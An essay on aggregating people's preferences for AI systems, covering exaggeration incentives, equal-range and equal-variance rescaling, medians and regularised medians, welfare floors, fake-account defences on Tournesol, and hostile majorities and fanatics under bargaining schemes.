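Any system that counts the intensity of preferences gives people a reason to overstate it. If a company added up how much its students said an answer mattered to them, low-income students could get the chatbot to mention Pell Grants by exaggerating their need for them, and other students could respond by exaggerating how much the topic bores them. A rule that limits each person's effect on the result can weaken or remove the incentive to exaggerate, whatever that person's utilities are. But such rules limit people one at a time, so they do little about groups that act together or about wishes that are hostile but not strong.

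### What exaggeration buys

In the ten-person example, B wins by 20 to 9 if everyone is honest. The nine can reverse this by each claiming a gain of 3, which adds up to 27. The tenth can then claim 30, and the nine can respond by claiming 4 each. Under a plain sum, a bigger claim always brings more influence, so the escalation has no end.

Clipping stops exaggeration at the limit, but everyone who understands the rule reports the limit, so the result becomes a majority vote. With a cap of 5, the nine who prefer A each claim 5, and A wins by 45 to 5. In Pearce's kindergarten, four children who each claim the limit for an extra toy outvote a fifth whose life is at stake, because she can't claim more than the limit either.

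Equal range scales each person's preferences from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best. With two options, this leaves nothing to exaggerate, but with more, people can misreport the ones in between. The AI researcher Abram Demski thinks the best strategy is to report 0 for every option below some threshold and 1 for every option above it. Equal range then becomes approval voting, in which people name the options they can accept. Demski adds that if people can't lie, they would gain by actually coming to see each option as entirely good or entirely bad, and he suggests that political outrage may work this way.

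Equal variance penalises this strategy. Suppose someone values four options at 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1. She thinks any two are equally likely to be in a close contest, and that her chance of deciding it is proportional to the gap she reports between them. Her expected benefit from each pair is then proportional to the reported gap times the true gap. Averaged over all pairs, this is proportional to the covariance between her reported and true utilities.

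| Rule | Covariance if she reports 0, 0.4, 0.6, 1 | Covariance if she reports 0, 0, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal range | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Equal variance | 0.36 | 0.30 |

A person gains by exaggerating if the system rescales everyone's scores to the same range. She loses if it rescales them to the same variance, because pushing options to the extremes raises her variance and the system then divides her scores by a larger number. In general, among reports with the same variance, the one that matches her true preferences has the highest covariance with them.

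Demski reports that the voting theorist Jameson Quinn nevertheless warned him strongly against equal variance. Honest reporting is the best strategy only if everyone has the same beliefs about which outcomes are likely, and Quinn thinks this is far from true in practice. If the woman in the example learns that only the two middle options have a chance, she can report 0.5, 0, 1 and 0.5. Equal variance then gives her a gap of 2.83 between those two, compared with 0.55 for an honest report. With 10,000 options, the same trick gives her a gap of 141, while equal range would never give her more than 1.

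Quinn also objects that a voting method should be judged by how good its results are for people, and that resistance to strategy is only a means to that. Demski finds this slightly circular when the method is meant to define what a good result is. He says he didn't follow all of Quinn's reasoning, but he ended up thinking equal range was probably better in practice, since approval voting is a fairly good system.

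Annotators can exaggerate too, by choosing their preferred answer more consistently. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone whose preferred answer leads by 1 chooses it 73% of the time. If she pretends the lead is 5, she chooses it 99.3% of the time. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a simplified model of standard training, exaggerating always helps her, though by less and less as she approaches 100%. Once every annotator always chooses the answer she prefers, training amounts to a separate vote on each question, and nobody can gain by lying. That result covers systems that choose between two answers at a time, so it doesn't remove the incentive to misreport under Borda count.

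The paper also cites work by Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues, who show that annotators can steer standard training by misreporting their preferences, and propose a median-based method that nearly removes the incentive to do so. It is less clear how much this matters today. In an earlier version of their paper, Wojtowicz and colleagues write that misreporting is not yet a major issue for chatbots but will probably become one as AI systems make more consequential decisions.

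### The median and its price

As in the example of the ten people who named a level of caution for a chatbot, one extreme answer moves the average but not the median. Milder misreporting doesn't help either. Suppose five people name 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9, so the median is 5. If the person who wants 6 names a higher number, the median stays at 5. If she names 1, it falls to 3, which is further from what she wants.

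The median limits the effect of exaggeration because it doesn't depend on how far away from it people are. For the same reason, it can't reflect the strength of a real need. The person who asked for 9 might have a condition that makes careless medical advice dangerous for her, but she has exactly as much effect on the result as someone who wants 5.1 and hardly cares.

A median also gives one person a lot of power when opinion is split. If two people say 0 and two say 100, a fifth can put the median anywhere in between. If only one person has rated something, the median is that person's rating. This is common on large platforms, where most items have few ratings or none.

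Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, therefore ask for a stricter limit. Removing any one voter should never change an option's score by more than a chosen amount $L$. Neither the average nor the median meets this condition. Their alternative, the quadratically regularised median, is the value of $z$ that minimises

$$\frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_n |z - \theta_n|,$$

where $\theta_n$ is the score that voter $n$ gives. We can picture each voter pulling the result towards her own score with a force of 1, however far away it is, while a spring pulls it back towards zero with a force of $z/L$. One voter's pull is enough to stretch the spring by $L$ and no further. The table uses $L = 0.1$.

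| Ratings | Average | Median | Regularised median |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person gives 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| One person gives 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Five people give 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ten people give 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten people give 1 and one gives 1,000 | 91.8 | 1 | 1 |

The third row shows the drawback. Five people agree completely, but the method gives them half of what they ask for. Like regularisation in a reward model, it keeps scores low where there is little data, so it can undervalue an answer that only a few people need.

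People also use rating scales differently. A reviewer who rates only excellent films may give the worst of them a 2, and rescaling her ratings without comparing them to anyone else's can't show that her 2 is equivalent to another reviewer's 9. Allouah and colleagues' full method, Mehestan, compares each pair of voters on options that both have rated to put everyone on a common scale. It limits each voter's effect on the scale as well as on the final score. They prove that if all voters share the same underlying preferences, the method recovers them once enough people have rated each option. For four options worth −2, −1, 1 and 2, with $L = 0.1$, the guarantee requires more than 1,280 ratings of each option, and halving $L$ doubles that number.

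In simulations with 150 voters and 300 options, Mehestan did well with far fewer ratings than the guarantee requires. With $L = 0.1$ it was only slightly less accurate than with no limit, and it stayed much more accurate when some voters submitted the same random scores for every option. When honest ratings were very scarce, however, a plain median of individually rescaled scores did better. All the honest voters in these simulations agreed, so the tests measure how well the method finds a consensus but provide little evidence about how it treats an intense minority. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no method that limits each voter's influence in this way can always recover a view held by a majority but not by everyone.

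### Measuring one person's effect on everyone else

A limit on how far someone can move a score applies equally whether the movement helps other people or hurts them. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure the help and the harm directly. They assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features. They describe a trained system by its impact, $\psi$, which lists how much more of each feature the system's choices deliver, on average, than a coin toss between the two available answers would. If $\theta_m$ lists how much person $m$ values each feature, her welfare is $\theta_m \cdot \psi$, the sum of each amount times its value to her.

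To find person $n$'s effect on person $m$, they compare the system with one trained on everybody except $n$:

$$\Gamma_{n,m} = \theta_m \cdot (\psi - \psi_{-n}).$$

Suppose a chatbot delivers 0.3 units of caution and 0.1 of detail, but would have delivered 0.4 of caution and 0.1 of detail if Ivan had never taken part. Mary values caution at 2 and detail at 1. Ivan's participation therefore lowers her welfare by 0.2, from 0.9 to 0.7.

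A developer can use this framework to set a welfare floor, so that the system maximises total welfare while keeping everyone at or above a stated level. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the solution is an ordinary weighted sum that gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the floor.

In the ten-person example, a system that maximizes an unrestricted sum always chooses B. Compared with a coin toss between the policies, the tenth person gains 10 and each of the other nine loses 0.5. If nobody may lose more than 0.1 compared with the coin toss, the system chooses B only 60% of the time. This floor raises the weight of each of the nine from 1 to about 2.2, so the two policies tie and the system can mix them.

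A floor therefore works differently from a cap. It gives more influence to whoever is being hurt, without directly reducing anyone's claim. But it also rewards exaggeration. Suppose thirty people would each gain 1 from A, and Ivan would gain 1 from B. With the same floor, the system can choose A up to 60% of the time before Ivan's loss reaches 0.1. If he claims that B is worth 20 to him, the system can choose A only 50.5% of the time before his apparent loss reaches 0.1.

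A strict floor can also let one person block another entirely. If Ivan wants the exact opposite of whatever Mary wants, any gain for her is an equal loss for him. A system that must leave nobody worse off than a coin toss then cannot make Mary better off overall. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest several other floors, such as letting each person lose up to a fixed share of the most they could have gained. Such a floor doesn't depend on the size of people's scales, so Ivan's claim of 20 would get him nothing.

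They also describe a limit on how much including one person can harm the others. For each person, the average welfare of everyone else must not fall more than a set amount below a reference level. This lowers the relative weight of people whose wishes cause harm, whereas a floor raises the weight of people who suffer it. With a coin toss as the reference and a limit of 0.1, the limit also holds B to 60% in the ten-person example. Because it restricts only an average, it can allow severe harm to one person if the others gain.

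Wojtowicz and colleagues tested welfare floors using real people's choices in four areas, but didn't test the limit on harm to others. The chatbot data came from 2,387 annotators. Without a floor, some annotators did worse than they would have under a coin toss, whether the system maximised total welfare, used standard training or followed a randomly chosen annotator on each question. Floors removed those losses but reduced average welfare, mostly because of the protection given to a small number of people.

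Following a random annotator is a useful comparison because nobody gains by lying. In theory it can do very badly. In the ten-person example it chooses A 90% of the time, which leaves the group 4.4 worse off in total than a coin toss would, while always choosing B would leave it 5.5 better off than a coin toss. The losses in the real data were smaller. In the table, the average margin is the average gap between the majority's share and the minority's, so 0.66 means a typical split of 83% to 17%. The last column shows how well two estimates of people's effects on each other agreed when each used half of the data, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

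| Choices about | Share of possible welfare lost by following a random person | Average margin | Agreement between the two halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which patient gets a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Chatbot answers | 26.0% | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Where to send donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Whom a vehicle should spare in a crash | 41.8% | 0.41 | 0.08 |

The last column shows how unreliable the estimates of who harms whom are. For chatbot answers, they depend heavily on which half of the data we use, and for the crash dilemmas they are close to noise. A developer who used them to decide whose influence to reduce would often pick the wrong person. A separate weakness is that the welfare figures come from fitting the Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices, which treats consistency as intensity.

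### Copies and allies

A limit on each person's influence depends on the system counting people correctly. If one voter can move a score by at most $L$, then $F$ voters acting together can move it by up to $F \times L$. With $L = 0.1$, someone who opens 100 accounts can move it by up to 10.

Copies can completely defeat a limit on harm to others. Suppose the tenth person in the example gets a twin who also gains 20 from B. The system checks the tenth person's effect on the average welfare of everyone else, which now includes the twin. Always choosing B lowers the nine's total welfare by 4.5 and raises the twin's by 10, so the average rises. The same happens when the system checks the twin, so neither of them reaches the limit, and B goes from 60% to 100%. A welfare floor would still hold, because it applies to each of the nine separately, and adding copies doesn't reduce their losses.

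Tournesol, a website where volunteers score how widely YouTube videos deserve to be recommended, has to deal with fake accounts. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes the scoring system the site has used since 2023. An account earns full trust if its owner verifies an email address from a domain that doesn't hand out addresses freely, such as that of the World Health Organization. Trusted users can vouch for others, who can vouch for more people in turn, but trust falls by a fifth at each step and no account's trust can exceed 1.

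By design, a user can't create unlimited trust by vouching for more people. Each of her vouches has a weight of 1/(5 + n), where n is the number of people she vouches for. If a trusted user vouches for 1,000 fake accounts, those accounts receive about 0.8 units of trust in total. Hoang and colleagues prove that her vouches can't add more than 4 units across the whole site, even if the fake accounts vouch for one another.

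Tournesol still gives accounts with no trust a little voting power. On each video, the extra voting power for accounts with too little trust can't exceed 2 votes plus a tenth of the raters' total trust. If 50 fully trusted people have publicly rated a video, 1,000 fake accounts share 7 votes. On a video that no trusted user has rated, the fake accounts share 2 votes and face no opposition, so Tournesol also limits how far each vote can move a score.

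These safeguards treat an honest person who has no institutional email address and no friends on the site the same way as a fake account. If low-income students were less likely to have either, the safeguards would reduce the influence of the people the Pell Grants example is about.

Identity checks cannot stop allies from coordinating, because they are separate people. Two hundred users who agree to promote a video may be running a campaign, or they may just like it. Giving people less weight because they agree with each other would discount most of what makes a vote useful.

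### A hostile majority

Suppose 51 people would mildly enjoy seeing the other 49 lose their homes. Each of the 51 gains 1, and each of the 49 loses 50. The hostile wishes are all too weak for a cap to affect, and nobody is exaggerating or using a fake account.

| Rule | For the policy | Against it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 51 | 2,450 | They keep their homes |
| Sum with a cap of 5 per person | 51 | 245 | They keep their homes |
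| Sum with a cap of 1 per person | 51 | 49 | They lose their homes |
| Equal range over these two options | 51 | 49 | They lose their homes |
| Majority vote | 51 | 49 | They lose their homes |

Only the intensity of the victims' preferences protects them, so a tighter cap makes things worse. The median also fails, because it is 1 if the 51 supporters rate the policy at 1 and the 49 victims rate it at −1. The regularised median with $L = 0.1$ is 0.2, which is much closer to neutral but still positive. If the group follows a randomly chosen person on each question, the 49 lose their homes 51% of the time.

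A welfare floor, which is a rule that nobody may end up worse off than some baseline, does better, but only if the baseline is sensible. If the baseline is a coin toss between evicting the 49 and leaving them alone, then leaving them alone for certain makes the other 51 worse off than the baseline, so the rule would force the system to toss the coin. If the baseline is that people keep the homes they already have, the same rule protects the 49 completely. A right to one's home would also protect them completely, without weighing anyone's enjoyment.

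### Bargaining under the threat of a random draw

Some proposals give minorities bargaining power so that a bare majority can't do whatever it likes. One builds on coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. People might still disagree even then. In the parliamentarian version, each person has an imaginary delegate, and the delegates negotiate and vote on what the AI should do. They must act as though the winner will be drawn at random, with each option's chance equal to its share of the vote. No draw takes place, but acting as though one will gives every delegate something to trade. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a parliament of this sort in 2009 for people who are unsure which moral theory is right.

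Thomas Cederborg, who raised the case of Bob against equal variance, argues that this arrangement gives the most power to whoever wants to do the most harm. He imagines a few fanatics who sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst punishment an AI could devise. Suppose there is one fanatic for every 99 heretics, with these utilities:

| | No punishment | Lesser punishment | Maximum punishment |
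|---|---|---|---|
| Fanatic | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Each heretic | 0 | −5,000 | −1,000,000 |

1. If the delegates can't agree, each votes for her own side's favourite. The heretics face a 1% chance of the maximum punishment, which is worth −10,000 to each of them.
2. The lesser punishment for certain is worth −5,000, so the heretics' delegates prefer it to the draw.
3. The fanatic's delegate prefers it too, since it is worth 0.2 to him and the draw is worth only 0.01.
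4. The delegates agree on the lesser punishment, and the AI carries it out, although 99% of people would have voted for no punishment at all.

If the maximum punishment were ten times worse, the heretics would accept a lesser one that was almost ten times worse too. The fanatic doesn't need to bluff, because he really wants them punished. In a milder version, Steve wants everyone else to suffer but will drop the demand in return for extra resources, such as a larger share of distant galaxies. The more hateful he is, the more he gets. Nash's bargaining solution also rewards threats, but someone has to make them, whereas under the parliament's rules Steve gets the same kind of advantage without making a threat.

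One reader replied that bounded utilities would solve the problem. They would certainly shrink it: if one person in a hundred is a fanatic and the lower limit is −1,000, the draw is worth −10 to each heretic, and none would accept a punishment worse than that. Cederborg answers that a clever enough AI could always devise something far worse than the lesser punishment, so the two would not end up close together near the bottom of anyone's scale. Both points seem right. Heretics would still accept any punishment less than a hundredth of the way to the bottom of their scale, which is bearable if the bottom is an ordinary misfortune but could still be horrific if it is the worst thing a superhuman mind could invent.

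Rescaling can reward the fanatic even without bargaining. Under equal range, the possible maximum punishment stretches each heretic's scale to a million, which shrinks all their other losses. The sum then favours any lesser punishment in which each heretic loses less than about 2,000. Stuart Armstrong's method measures each person's scale from her best outcome down to what she could expect if a randomly chosen person decided the outcome. It does much better because the fanatic would be chosen only 1% of the time, but it still allows a punishment in which each heretic loses about 20.

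### Preferences about other people's lives

The hostile majority and the fanatic both have wishes about what happens to somebody else, which has little to do with how strong those wishes are. Cederborg proposes to restrict such wishes. The system would count a preference about Steve only if it expresses concern for Steve's well-being, or if Steve would approve of counting it. Everyone else would have the same protection.

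This rule handles both of the previous cases, which no cap could do. The system ignores the fanatic's wish for punishment, so his delegate has nothing to threaten with, and the heretics have no reason to accept a lesser punishment. It also ignores the 51 people's enjoyment of other people's misery, however mild the enjoyment or large the majority. Restricting what preferences can be about therefore works better against hostile wishes than capping their strength.

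The rule on subjects works less well when people do harm for reasons that aren't about their victims. If the 51 want the other people's houses because they would like more space, their preference is about houses. A person who wants to turn all the world's farmland into a monument may have no opinion about the people who would starve. The rule doesn't limit either preference. A limit on strength would help against the monument, but the 49 need either to have their preferences counted at full intensity or to have a right to stay in their houses.

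Deciding what a preference is about is also difficult. A burglary victim may want the burglar in prison, and the burglar won't approve. The system could count her wish to be safe, which is about herself, and exclude her wish to see him punished, but many people would consider that second wish legitimate. A fanatic might sincerely claim to care about heretics' well-being because he believes punishment saves their souls. Cederborg thinks any common-sense reading of "well-being" would rule this out. That is probably true of torture, but it is less clear when a parent wants to stop an adult son from drinking.

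Kind preferences cause a different problem, which the rule does not fix. Suppose a slice of cake is worth 1 to whoever eats it. Ben and Cal each care half as much about other people's enjoyment as about their own, while Ann cares only about her own.

| Who gets the cake | Ann's utility | Ben's utility | Cal's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
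| Cal | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

A system that adds up these utilities gives the cake to Ann because she is selfish. Demski worries that this gives people an incentive to be selfish, and notes that a perfectly selfish person becomes the utility monster in a group of altruists. One solution is to count only what each person wants for herself, which makes the three equal again. A critic replied that caring about someone is a real preference, and that Ben gets some of what he wants when Ann eats the cake. Ann should have the cake if the purpose is to satisfy preferences, but if the purpose is to give each person an equal say over her own life, the system should leave Ben's and Cal's kindness out of the sum, and they can still give Ann their slices.

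A learned system faces a further obstacle because comparisons don't show what a preference is about. An annotator might mark down an answer that helps immigrants fill in a form because they spotted a mistake or because they don't want immigrants to get help, and the recorded comparison would be the same either way. A developer who wanted to count only the first reason would have to ask annotators for their reasons, and anyone with a hostile reason could say that there was a mistake.
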